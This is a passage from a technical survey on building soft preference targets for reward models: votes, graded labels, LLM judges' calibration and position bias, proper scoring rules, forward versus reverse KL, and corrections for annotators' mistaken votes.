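| Five levels | 0.02 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact p* | 0 | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The differences on held-out data are about as large as the variation between runs. The gains on RewardBench are much larger, up to five percentage points, and most of the improvement comes from adding the third level. But the labels were constructed to meet the unbiasedness condition, and drawing from the two nearest grades is the least noisy way to meet it. The model that supplied p* also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so finer labels passed on more of its knowledge of the kind of comparison the benchmark tests. The experiment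 supports the claim that finer labels help when they are accurate, but it provides little evidence about whether people can produce accurate ones.

A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 comparisons. Raising the share from zero to a quarter cut the log loss against the simulated p* from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Accuracy rose or fell by only a few points, so the ties mainly kept the margins from becoming too large. Models trained only on ties learned nothing, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

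Liu and colleagues prefer fixed grades to a 1967 model that gives ties their own probability and needs an extra parameter. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and that five grades would require even more parameters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats grades as intervals of the margin and learns the thresholds between them together with the scores. It uses the seven-grade labels of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which need six thresholds, or three if the scale is symmetric. With learned thresholds, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance that "slightly better" means 0.75, but does have to trust that the grades reflect a single underlying margin.

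### Targets from AI judges

Human votes cost money, so many developers ask a language model to judge the answers instead. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get a soft target from such a judge. The developer can ask the same question repeatedly and average the verdicts, ask the judge to state a probability, or read the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts before it outputs one.

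Kim and colleagues queried GPT-4o mini repeatedly for a maternal health programme that must decide which mothers its health workers should call. The model compared 50 pairs of candidate rules for each of 190 stated priorities, for a total of 9,500 comparisons, and made each comparison ten times. A seven-to-three split would again give 0.7, with the same standard error of 0.145. But all ten verdicts come from one model, so the split measures how consistent that model is.

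Reading the probabilities avoids the sampling error. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, or logit. If the verdict is a single token, "A" or "B", the judge's probability for A is

e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the two logits. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits in place of scores. If the judge answers at once, with no written reasoning, repeated queries at the standard sampling temperature would converge on the same number.

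When a judge model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the explanation settles the choice, and the verdict's probability ends up close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes. The spread of its verdict probabilities, measured as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.114 when it answered directly and 0.012 when it explained itself first. A developer who wants both reasoning and a soft target would have to sample several explanations and average their verdicts.

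Keeping the probabilities brought GPT-4o's judgments closer to the average human vote. In a version of the test that allowed ties, its squared error was 0.097 when the researchers used its average verdict and 0.154 when they used only its most probable one.

Judges also favour some answers because of their position. The common remedy is to show the two answers in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the target is 0.7. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, Wang, Zhang and Choi got 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench when they took the most probable verdict from each order and then combined the two. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first, because the less confident of two contradictory verdicts then counts for less.

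Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders removes its preference for a position but also weakens its preference for an answer, an error that *OSCAR* analyses. Suppose a judge would give A a probability of 0.70 if position had no effect, a margin of 0.847. The same judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, which adds 2.197 to the margin of whichever answer comes first. It then gives A a probability of 0.95 in first place and 0.21 in second, and the average is 0.58. For nearly equal answers, averaging multiplies the margin by 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equal answers minus the probability of choosing the second. Here D is 0.8, so only about 36% of the margin remains. In a real judge, Llama 4 Scout, averaging left sensitivity to quality at 54% of its position-adjusted value.

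Under this model, a developer with access to the probabilities can average the two log-odds instead. In the example, they are 3.044 and −1.350, and their average of 0.847 converts back to a probability of 0.70. Hard verdicts have infinite log-odds, so a developer who has only those must fit the position effect as a separate parameter, as *OSCAR* does.

Reward models can also provide targets, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns any score gap into a probability. That probability depends on the scale of the scores. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, but dividing the gap by a temperature of 2 gives 0.73. A reward model trained on majority labels has inflated margins, so every target it produces is too close to 0 or 1.

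### Why a judge's confidence is not a vote share

The number 0.7 can mean that 70% of people prefer A, or that a judge is 70% sure that A is better. The two values can easily differ. When p* is 0.7, a judge may be quite certain, and correct, that most people prefer A, and so reasonably report a confidence of 0.95. Training on text and on single correct answers does not particularly encourage a model to report p* rather than its confidence.

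*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' token probabilities with human votes on MT-Bench, where the labels are A, B and a tie. The KL divergence from the human distribution was 2.48 for GPT-4o and 3.36 for Qwen2.5 7B. A judge that always gave each label a probability of one third would score 1.10 at worst. The untuned judges did much worse because KL divergence rises steeply when a judge is confidently wrong. A label that a person chose but the judge gave a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9 on its own.

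Training Qwen on the most frequent human label reduced the divergence to 0.83, and training it on the human distribution reduced it to 0.68. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.0% with the first method and 63.6% with the second, so the training mostly changed the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues' MT-Bench results don't support their conclusion that more capable models come closer to human distributions without training. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest divergence of the four models, 1.58, and the lowest accuracy, 53.4%.

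These figures are harder to interpret when a comparison has few votes. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that only 961 of the 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons have more than one human judgment, so for the rest the "distribution" is a single vote. Chen and colleagues allow for this by training against the worst-case target distribution within a set distance of the observed vote shares. Without that step, training on distributions scored 0.831 on MT-Bench, practically the same as training on the most frequent label. The step probably works much as smoothing does, by keeping the model from fitting a single vote exactly.

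An LLM judge's uncertainty correlates weakly with human disagreement. On the 961 comparisons with repeated judgments, Wang, Zhang and Choi found rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.27 between the spread of GPT-4o's verdicts and the spread of human verdicts. These correlations are too weak for a developer to predict which comparisons people would disagree on.

Asking the judge to state a probability may work better than reading its token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 490 pairs of answers. When the token probability for answer A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. Stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle range, where they averaged 0.69 but A won 46% of the time.

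Some judges' probabilities do come close to the rate at which people make the same choice. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the authors judged answers written for particular students. When the judge, gpt-6-luna, gave an answer a probability of 0.8 or more, they chose that answer 81% of the time. Two authors are a small sample, but the result shows that a mismatch isn't inevitable.

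A developer can correct a judge by fitting a logistic curve to a modest number of human votes. The curve maps the judge's log-odds to the probability that a human votes for A. One vote on each of many comparisons is enough, because the curve has only two parameters and the errors of single votes average out. *DIAL* (2026) combines this kind of calibration with a correction for position bias. It estimates the judges' order effects separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the corrected judgments with human preferences.

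This kind of calibration is correct only on average. Suppose p* is 0.9 for half of the comparisons and 0.5 for the other half. A judge that answers 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its target is wrong by 0.2 on every comparison. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model can reproduce the overall shape of programmers' opinions of code without learning what drives their decisions in specific cases. To detect this failure, a developer needs some comparisons with many human votes each, so they can check the judge's number against the vote share for each comparison.

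## Choosing a loss between target and prediction

After setting a target for a comparison, the developer chooses a loss to measure how far the model's prediction is from that target. Log loss is the usual choice. Alternatives include squared error, absolute error, reverse KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the target is a single soft label of 0.7 and the model can predict any probability, all of these losses are lowest at a prediction of 0.7. The choice starts to matter when the same comparison has conflicting targets, such as when the model is trained on ten votes one at a time.

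### Which losses return the vote share

Suppose the model trains on the seven votes for A and the three for B as separate hard labels. If it predicts a probability q for A, its average loss per vote is

log loss: −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

squared error: 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

absolute error: 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

Suppose seven of ten votes favor A and three favor B, and a model predicts A with probability q. Averaged over the votes, log loss and squared error are lowest at q = 0.7. Absolute error is lowest at q = 1, where it is 0.30, compared with 0.42 at q = 0.7. A model trained with absolute error on all ten votes therefore learns the majority label, even though three of the votes are for B.

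A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where the aim is to reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the property for scores, which a forecaster tries to maximise; reversing a score's sign gives a loss. The logarithmic and quadratic scores are strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because the true probability ties with other predictions. In the running example, every prediction above 0.5 picks A and is wrong about three votes in ten. With two outcomes, absolute error is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual vote. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding score linear and show that it is improper.

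Their general theorem can be pictured by plotting a fixed prediction's expected loss against the vote share f. The plot is a straight line, because the expected loss weights the two possible losses by f and 1 − f. For a strictly proper loss, the lowest achievable expected loss is a curve that bends throughout, and each prediction's line touches it only where the vote share equals the prediction. The curve is the entropy for log loss and f(1 − f) for squared error. For absolute error, the lowest achievable expected loss is the smaller of f and 1 − f, which consists of two straight pieces, the lines for predictions of 0 and 1. A prediction of 0.7 is therefore best only at an even split, where it ties with every other prediction.

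A developer can also make log loss improper by accident. Suppose B is the safer answer, and the developer counts every vote for a safer answer twice. The model then trains on the equivalent of seven votes for A and six for B, and its best prediction is 7/13, or 0.54. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general formula for this distortion. A developer who knows the weights could invert the formula, but Gans points out that the weights can also change which distinctions a regularised model learns, and no later correction can restore the ones it fails to learn. He gives conditions under which it is better to learn undistorted probabilities and apply priorities such as safety afterwards.

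### Training on one vote at a time

Forward KL and squared error don't require the developer to compute a vote share at all. Write t for the target, which can be a hard label or a soft one. Log loss is linear in t, and forward KL differs from it only by the target's entropy, which has no effect on training. Squared error expands to

(t − q)² = t² − 2tq + q².

The t² term doesn't depend on the model, and the rest is linear in t. With either loss, training on ten hard labels therefore leads to the same best prediction as training on their average, 0.7. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* gives the general result that if a divergence derives from a loss on single observations, minimising the divergence from the observed distribution is equivalent to minimising the total loss over the observations.

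Absolute error does not have this property. On the averaged row it is |0.7 − q|, which is lowest at q = 0.7, but summed over the ten separate rows it is lowest at q = 1.

Reverse KL exchanges the target and the prediction:

KL(q, t) = q ln(q/t) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − t)).

For a hard label of 1, the last term divides by zero, so the loss is infinite unless q is exactly 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula never reaches at a finite margin. The developer therefore cannot use reverse KL with raw votes and has to construct a soft target first.

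Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the target and from the prediction to their midpoint. It stays finite on hard labels, where it is at most 0.693. But it isn't linear in the target either, and on ten separate votes it is lowest at a prediction of 0.82. No change to the per-vote loss can fix this. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by Savage that, with two outcomes, a symmetric divergence can come from a proper loss only if it is proportional to the squared difference between the probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric but doesn't have that form.

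### Two estimates for one comparison

Soft targets can conflict too. Suppose a comparison has two noisy estimates of p*, 0.9 and 0.5, and the training set contains both as separate rows. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the margin is q − t for each row. The two gradients cancel when

(q − 0.9) + (q − 0.5) = 0,

so q = 0.70. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the gradients of both KL directions for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the reverse KL gradient is

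q(1 − q) [m − ln(t/(1 − t))],

where m is the margin and the logarithm is the target's log-odds. The log-odds of 0.9 and 0.5 are 2.197 and 0, so the two gradients cancel at a margin of 1.099, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Forward KL averages the probabilities, while reverse KL averages the log-odds.

| Loss | Best prediction from ten separate votes | From one soft target of 0.7 | From targets of 0.9 and 0.5 |
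|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (forward KL) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Squared error | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.70 | any value from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Reverse KL | none, always infinite | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The better average depends on where the estimates come from. If they are vote shares from two batches of ten, split nine to one and five to five, then A has 14 of the 20 votes and 0.70 is the right answer. But if they come from an AI judge with a position bias, like the one in the earlier example, the log-odds average can be better. With that judge's two probabilities as separate training rows, a model trained with forward KL learns to predict 0.58, and one trained with reverse KL learns the unbiased 0.70. Averaging the log-odds first and training with log loss also gives 0.70, so the developer doesn't need reverse KL.

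Averaging log-odds works badly when a target is close to 0 or 1. If a developer tries to make raw votes usable for reverse KL by replacing each 0 with a small number c and each 1 with 1 − c, the best margin for the ten votes is 0.4 ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0.

| Labels for A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
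| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The choice of c hardly matters with forward KL once c is small, but it determines the prediction with reverse KL. With reverse KL, the model's prediction gets closer to the majority label as the labels get closer to the original votes.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A model can approach the same best prediction at very different speeds under different losses. The table gives each loss's gradient with respect to the margin for a target of 0.7 when the model is almost certain that B wins.

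| Loss | Gradient at q = 0.01 | Gradient at q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (forward KL) | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Reverse KL | −0.054 | −0.0010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.020 | −0.0004 |
| Squared error | −0.014 | −0.0001 |

Log loss has the largest gradient where the prediction is furthest from the target. The gradients of the other losses contain the factor q(1 − q), which is close to zero for any confident prediction, even a wrong one. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, derives the same effect for reverse KL over many possible tokens. If the model gives almost no probability to a token that its teacher prefers, reverse KL does almost nothing directly to raise that probability. The paper suggests that this may be why forward KL did better when the teacher's useful guidance was limited to the first few tokens.

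A small gradient can be an advantage when the vote is wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives A a probability of 0.99, and an annotator clicks B by accident. The gradient from that vote is 0.99 under log loss and 0.02 under squared error. The reward model uses the same parameters for all comparisons, so this one mistake can disturb its predictions on other comparisons about 50 times as much under log loss as under squared error.

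With squared error, the slip still affects the final prediction. The gradient on any vote is the log loss gradient multiplied by 2q(1 − q), which weakens votes for A and B by the same factor, so the best prediction is still the vote share with the slips included. The factor also slows learning when the vote is right and the model is wrong, as the table shows.

Absolute error does resist slips. Each vote pushes the margin towards its answer with the same strength, q(1 − q), so the prediction always moves towards the majority answer. If seven of ten annotators vote for A and three for B, absolute error on the raw votes leads to a prediction of 1, while log loss leads to 0.7. The prediction of 1 is correct if all ten prefer A and three misclicked, but if those three really do prefer B, it ignores their preference and 0.7 is correct. The choice between these losses is therefore partly an assumption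 about why the votes conflict.

### The mode-covering argument

Many papers choose between forward and reverse KL by how each treats modes, the peaks of a distribution. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Forward KL averages over the target, so it heavily penalises a curve that misses either peak, and the best curve is centred between them. Reverse KL averages over the model's own distribution, so it only slightly penalises a curve on one peak for missing the other, and it has a local minimum near each peak.

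Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, applies this idea to preference labels. He trains with forward KL because it is "mode-covering", which he says makes it robust to soft and noisy targets. He calls reverse KL brittle under label noise.

The bell curve misses a peak because it has only one, but a reward model that can set the margin freely can match any split between a vote's two outcomes. Both KL directions are zero when the prediction equals the target and positive everywhere else, so both have their minimum at the target of 0.7. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) states that, for distributions in general, forward and reverse KL have the same solution if the model can represent the target, though training with reverse KL can get stuck before reaching it.

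A model that can match the target minimises reverse KL by doing so, but some accounts claim that reverse KL favours collapse even then. *TMPO* (2026), on training image generators, argues that a model can collapse to one mode "without penalty" because an outcome with zero predicted probability adds nothing to the sum. In the running example, dropping B does reduce B's term to zero, but B's 0.3 moves to A, and A's term becomes ln(1/0.7), or 0.357. So reverse KL does penalise collapse, although the penalty is finite rather than infinite as in forward KL. Singh and colleagues make a related mistake when they say that reverse KL for a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is lowest at (1, 0, 0). Its value there is 0.51, compared with zero at the target. This doesn't affect their experiments, which used log loss.

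The two directions lead to different predictions when the model can't match every target. Suppose 70% of people choose A in one comparison and 99% in another, and the model's structure forces the second margin to be twice the first. Matching the targets would require margins of 0.85 and 4.60, so the model can't match both.

| Loss | Prediction for the 0.70 target | Prediction for the 0.99 target |
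|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Forward KL | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Reverse KL | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Reverse KL fits the nearly unanimous comparison best and the divided one worst, a mild form of the behaviour in the bell-curve example. Squared error does the opposite. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference between squared error and log loss by treating each as a sum over yes-or-no decisions with different probability thresholds. Squared error weights every threshold equally, while log loss weights a threshold of c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as 0.5. In this example, though, the choice of loss changes each prediction by no more than 0.06, much less than the standard error of 0.145 for a ten-vote share.

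The mode-covering argument is stronger for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens at every step. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two directions of KL divergence are equivalent only if the student model has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, which rarely happens with language models. But *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that mode-seeking divergences often perform better, and tries to make training more mode-seeking. Its advice concerns a language model's distribution over whole answers, so it doesn't settle which loss to use for a two-outcome vote.

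Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL are hard to find because methods usually differ in other ways too. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *FlowCPO* that their forward-KL method for image generators scored 0.84 on the GenEval benchmark, compared with 0.81 for a method they classify as implicitly reverse KL. The two methods also use the rejected images differently, so the gain may not come from the KL direction.

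Wang's experiments don't test his claim about preference labels, because none of the methods he compares on noisy preferences uses reverse KL. He trained small networks, with at most about 260,000 parameters, to pick the best of four candidates under twelve kinds and levels of artificial noise. He mainly compares standard DPO with an anchored version, which measures the model's log-probabilities relative to those of a reference model trained for 30 steps on clean data.

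Wang's comparison of soft and hard labels gives little support to the idea that forward KL makes soft targets robust to noise. Soft labels scored higher than hard ones in nine of the twelve settings with anchoring, but in only two of the twelve without it. Wang reports that hard labels won in seven settings and soft labels in five, which matches neither count from his table of results. His measure, the average probability given to the best candidate, is also a linear score of the kind that Gneiting and Raftery show to be improper. It rewards a model for being confident in the right candidate, so it doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities match a divided vote.

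## Separating mistaken votes from real differences of opinion

A model trained with log loss reproduces the vote share, including any mistaken votes. If A gets seven of ten votes and some of the three votes for B are mistakes, 0.7 understates the share of annotators who prefer A, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias. A developer who knows the flip rate, which is how often annotators mistakenly vote for the option they don't prefer, can correct for it with simple algebra. Finding the flip rate is harder, because a mistaken vote and a sincere minority opinion look the same in the data.

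### The effect of random flips

Let p* here be the chance that a new annotator prefers A, before any slip. An annotator votes for A either because they prefer A and don't slip, with probability (1 − ε)p*, or because they prefer B and do slip, with probability ε(1 − p*). The expected vote share is the sum of the two:

(1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*) = (1 − 2ε)p* + ε.

Setting this equal to the observed share f and solving for p* gives

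p* = (f − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With an observed vote share f = 0.7 and a slip rate ε = 0.1, the corrected share p* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Slips pull vote shares toward 0.5, and the correction multiplies each share's distance from 0.5 by 1/(1 − 2ε). As long as ε is below 0.5, the correction never changes which answer wins.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. At ε = 0.1, it raises the standard error of a ten-vote share from 0.145 to 0.18. It can also produce impossible values, since a ten-to-nothing vote gives 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If all ten annotators prefer A, this happens 35% of the time. These high estimates offset the low ones from other votes, so capping the estimate at 1 makes it too low on average.

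### Correcting the prediction or the loss

One way to use the formula in training is to put the flips into the model's prediction. If q is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers A, the chance of a recorded vote for A is

r = (1 − 2ε)q + ε.

The developer applies log loss to r instead of q. The loss is lowest when r equals the vote share, so in the running example r settles at 0.7 and q at 0.75.

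Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this adjustment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People chose between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. A random answer is right half the time, so the flip rate is 5% and r = 0.9q + 0.05. If A's score exceeds B's by 10, the plain Bradley–Terry model gives B about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen. With the adjustment, B's chance never falls below one in 20, so a mistaken vote for B adds at most 3.0 to the loss instead of 10.

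Like squared error, the adjustment also limits how much one mistaken vote changes the model, but it slows learning when the model is confidently wrong. For an accidental vote for B at q = 0.99, the gradient is 0.15 instead of 0.99.

The alternative is to leave the prediction alone and correct the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), gave a general recipe for classifiers, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to preferences. They developed it for DPO, but it works equally well for a reward model. Write ℓ(recorded) for the log loss on the recorded vote and ℓ(opposite) for the log loss on the opposite vote. The corrected loss is

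[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded) − ε ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the annotator prefers A. The record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected value of the numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(A) − ε ℓ(B)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(B) − ε ℓ(A)].

The terms in ℓ(B) cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(A) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(A). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(A), the loss on the vote the annotator meant to cast.

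The corrected loss is ordinary log loss with targets outside the usual range of 0 to 1. At ε = 0.1, a vote for A has a target of 1.125 and a vote for B has a target of −0.125. Seven votes for A and three for B give an average target of 0.75, which is the correct share for A after adjusting for mistaken votes.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare their loss, which subtracts the ε term, with conservative DPO, which adds it. Adding the term is label smoothing with α = ε, and it gives the running example a target of 0.66, which is further from 0.75 than the raw share was.

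Correcting the prediction and correcting the loss have very different effects on a unanimous comparison. With a single vote for A, the gradient of the adjusted-prediction loss approaches zero as q approaches 1. The gradient of the corrected loss is q − 1.125, which never gets closer to zero than −0.125, so the margin keeps growing at a steady rate and the loss falls without limit. If a dataset has one vote per comparison, every comparison is unanimous, and the corrected loss would reward a model with enough capacity for memorising them more than plain log loss would. Bounded model outputs prevent the loss from falling without limit, and Chowdhury and colleagues assume them in their bound on the loss's variance.

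Flipped labels also slow learning. In their analysis, which assumes a log-linear language model and good coverage of the possible answers, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the bound for labels with no flips therefore takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. They report that their loss handled noisy labels better than plain or conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. But they added the noise themselves, so the experiments don't establish that real annotators' mistakes follow the same pattern.

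### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The correction assumes that ε is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If those data contain the same mistakes, a good score doesn't prove that ε is right.

If A's vote share is 0.7, assuming a flip rate of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.83 for A's true share, and assuming 0.3 gives exactly 1. If no votes were mistaken and three annotators in ten really do prefer B, a developer who assumes a rate of 0.2 trains the model as though only 17% did, which removes nearly half of B's support.

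Mistakes may also favour one side. Let ε_A be the chance that someone who prefers A votes for B, and ε_B the chance that someone who prefers B votes for A. The correction becomes

p* = (f − ε_B) / (1 − ε_A − ε_B).

Natarajan and colleagues allow for such unequal rates. If both rates are 0.1, the estimate is 0.75 as before. If ε_A is 0.02 and ε_B is 0.18, the estimate is 0.65, and swapping the two rates gives 0.85. Unequal rates can also change which answer gets the majority. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer A, but A always appears first and a fifth of those who prefer B click the first answer out of habit. A then gets 56% of the votes, and a correction that assumes equal rates of 0.1 moves the estimate further from the true 45%, to 57.5%.

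The chance of a mistaken vote also depends on how close the answers are. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, analyses reinforcement learning from comparisons alone and shows that a constant flip rate ε multiplies the expected signal from every comparison by 1 − 2ε. If the flips mostly occur near ties, clear comparisons keep almost all of their signal. In his experiments, a flip rate of 25% made training collapse when flips were equally likely however far apart the answers were, but barely affected it when they were concentrated near ties.

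The Bradley–Terry model already predicts nearly even votes for nearly equal answers. A developer who measures inconsistency on close comparisons and then uses that rate as ε for all comparisons counts the same randomness twice. The constant in Christiano and colleagues' model is the rate at which people get clear comparisons wrong.

### What can reveal the flip rate

Votes on one comparison can't determine the flip rate ε, however many there are. Suppose each independent vote has a 0.7 chance of going to A. It could be that nobody slips and 70% of people prefer A, that 10% of votes are slips and 75% prefer A, or that 30% of votes are slips and everyone prefers A. Any given sequence of votes has the same probability under all three explanations. A million votes would establish the 0.7 very precisely but rule out only flip rates above 0.3.

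Other comparisons can narrow the range. If 98% of a large number of votes on one comparison go the same way, a flip rate that is the same for every comparison can't exceed 2%. But annotators probably make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons, so the limit may not hold for hard ones.

A second vote from the same person helps more. If each annotator has a fixed preference and votes against it by mistake with probability ε, independently each time, the probability that their two votes match is (1 − ε)² for both being right plus ε² for both being wrong. The table applies this formula to the running example, treating 0.7 as the exact long-run vote share.

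| Flip rate | Share who prefer A | Same person votes the same way twice | Two different people vote the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 100% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 82% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 68% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 58% | 58% |

Two different people agree 58% of the time in every row, so we need to compare each annotator's repeated judgments of the same item to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. If people agree with themselves no more often than with one another, stable differences of opinion explain none of the split.

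Repeated judgments don't always separate mistakes from real preferences. An annotator with a 0.7 chance of choosing A on any occasion will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, so a low match rate can reflect indifference rather than carelessness. A high match rate doesn't rule out mistakes either, because an annotator who overlooks the same factual error twice will look perfectly reliable.

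Items with known answers reveal the second kind of mistake. If an annotator gets two of 20 such items wrong, their flip rate is around 0.1. But preference comparisons with known answers are hard to find. Two texts that are identical except for a typo would qualify, but comparisons this clear-cut are easier than typical ones, so the estimated flip rate will tend to be too low.

The remaining option needs neither repeats nor known answers, only annotators who have judged many of the same items. Suppose each item has one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. For two annotators with flip rates ε₁ and ε₂, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). If the first and second annotators agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, these differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

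(1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so ε₁ is 0.1, and the other two rates come out at 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation takes for granted that the annotators do better than chance. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) studies how to recover annotators' error rates from pairwise statistics of this kind.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene developed the standard method for annotators who label the same items in 1979, to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a perfect annotator's matrix as having ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two labels and equal error rates in both directions, the matrix reduces to a single flip rate.

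The algorithm can begin with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item. It then estimates how common each answer is overall, and estimates each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the provisional answers. Next it calculates the probability of each answer for every item, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. This method is an instance of expectation–maximisation, which searches for the error rates that make the observed labels most likely. It can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess.

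*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the algorithm with two AI classifiers as the annotators. It starts the algorithm from 400 human-labelled items and adds imaginary counts to the confusion matrices, much like the imaginary votes of a Beta prior. The rate at which two annotators agree gives only one equation for their two unknown flip rates, so the human labels have to supply the remaining information.

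For vote counts, the recalculation step can be done by hand. Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand and all ten annotators have a flip rate of 0.1. Each vote for A multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each vote for B divides them by 9. A seven-to-three split for A therefore gives A odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. If the three who chose B had flip rates of 0.02 and the other seven had rates of 0.3, the odds would favour B by about 300 to 1.

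Using 0.9998 as a soft target would have the same problem as using an AI judge's confidence, because it is the probability that A is the right answer, not the share of people who prefer A. On a matter of taste, that probability may have no meaning. The model assumes that an annotator behaves the same way throughout and that their answer depends on the item only through its true label (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021), so it cannot represent two people who disagree and are both right.

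Suppose seven annotators prefer long answers and three prefer short ones. In half of the comparisons, one answer is clearly better and all ten choose it. In the other half, the answers differ only in length, and the majority chooses the long one. The three dissenters therefore appear to be wrong half the time. The algorithm estimates their flip rate at 0.5 and gives their votes no weight, even on the clear comparisons, where they were always right. This weighting is sensible for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a proof is valid, but on matters of taste it treats annotators with a consistent minority preference as if they were careless.

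### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test–retest study. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one of which the model wrote with access to personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same answers again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First preference | Chose the same side again | Rate |
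|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

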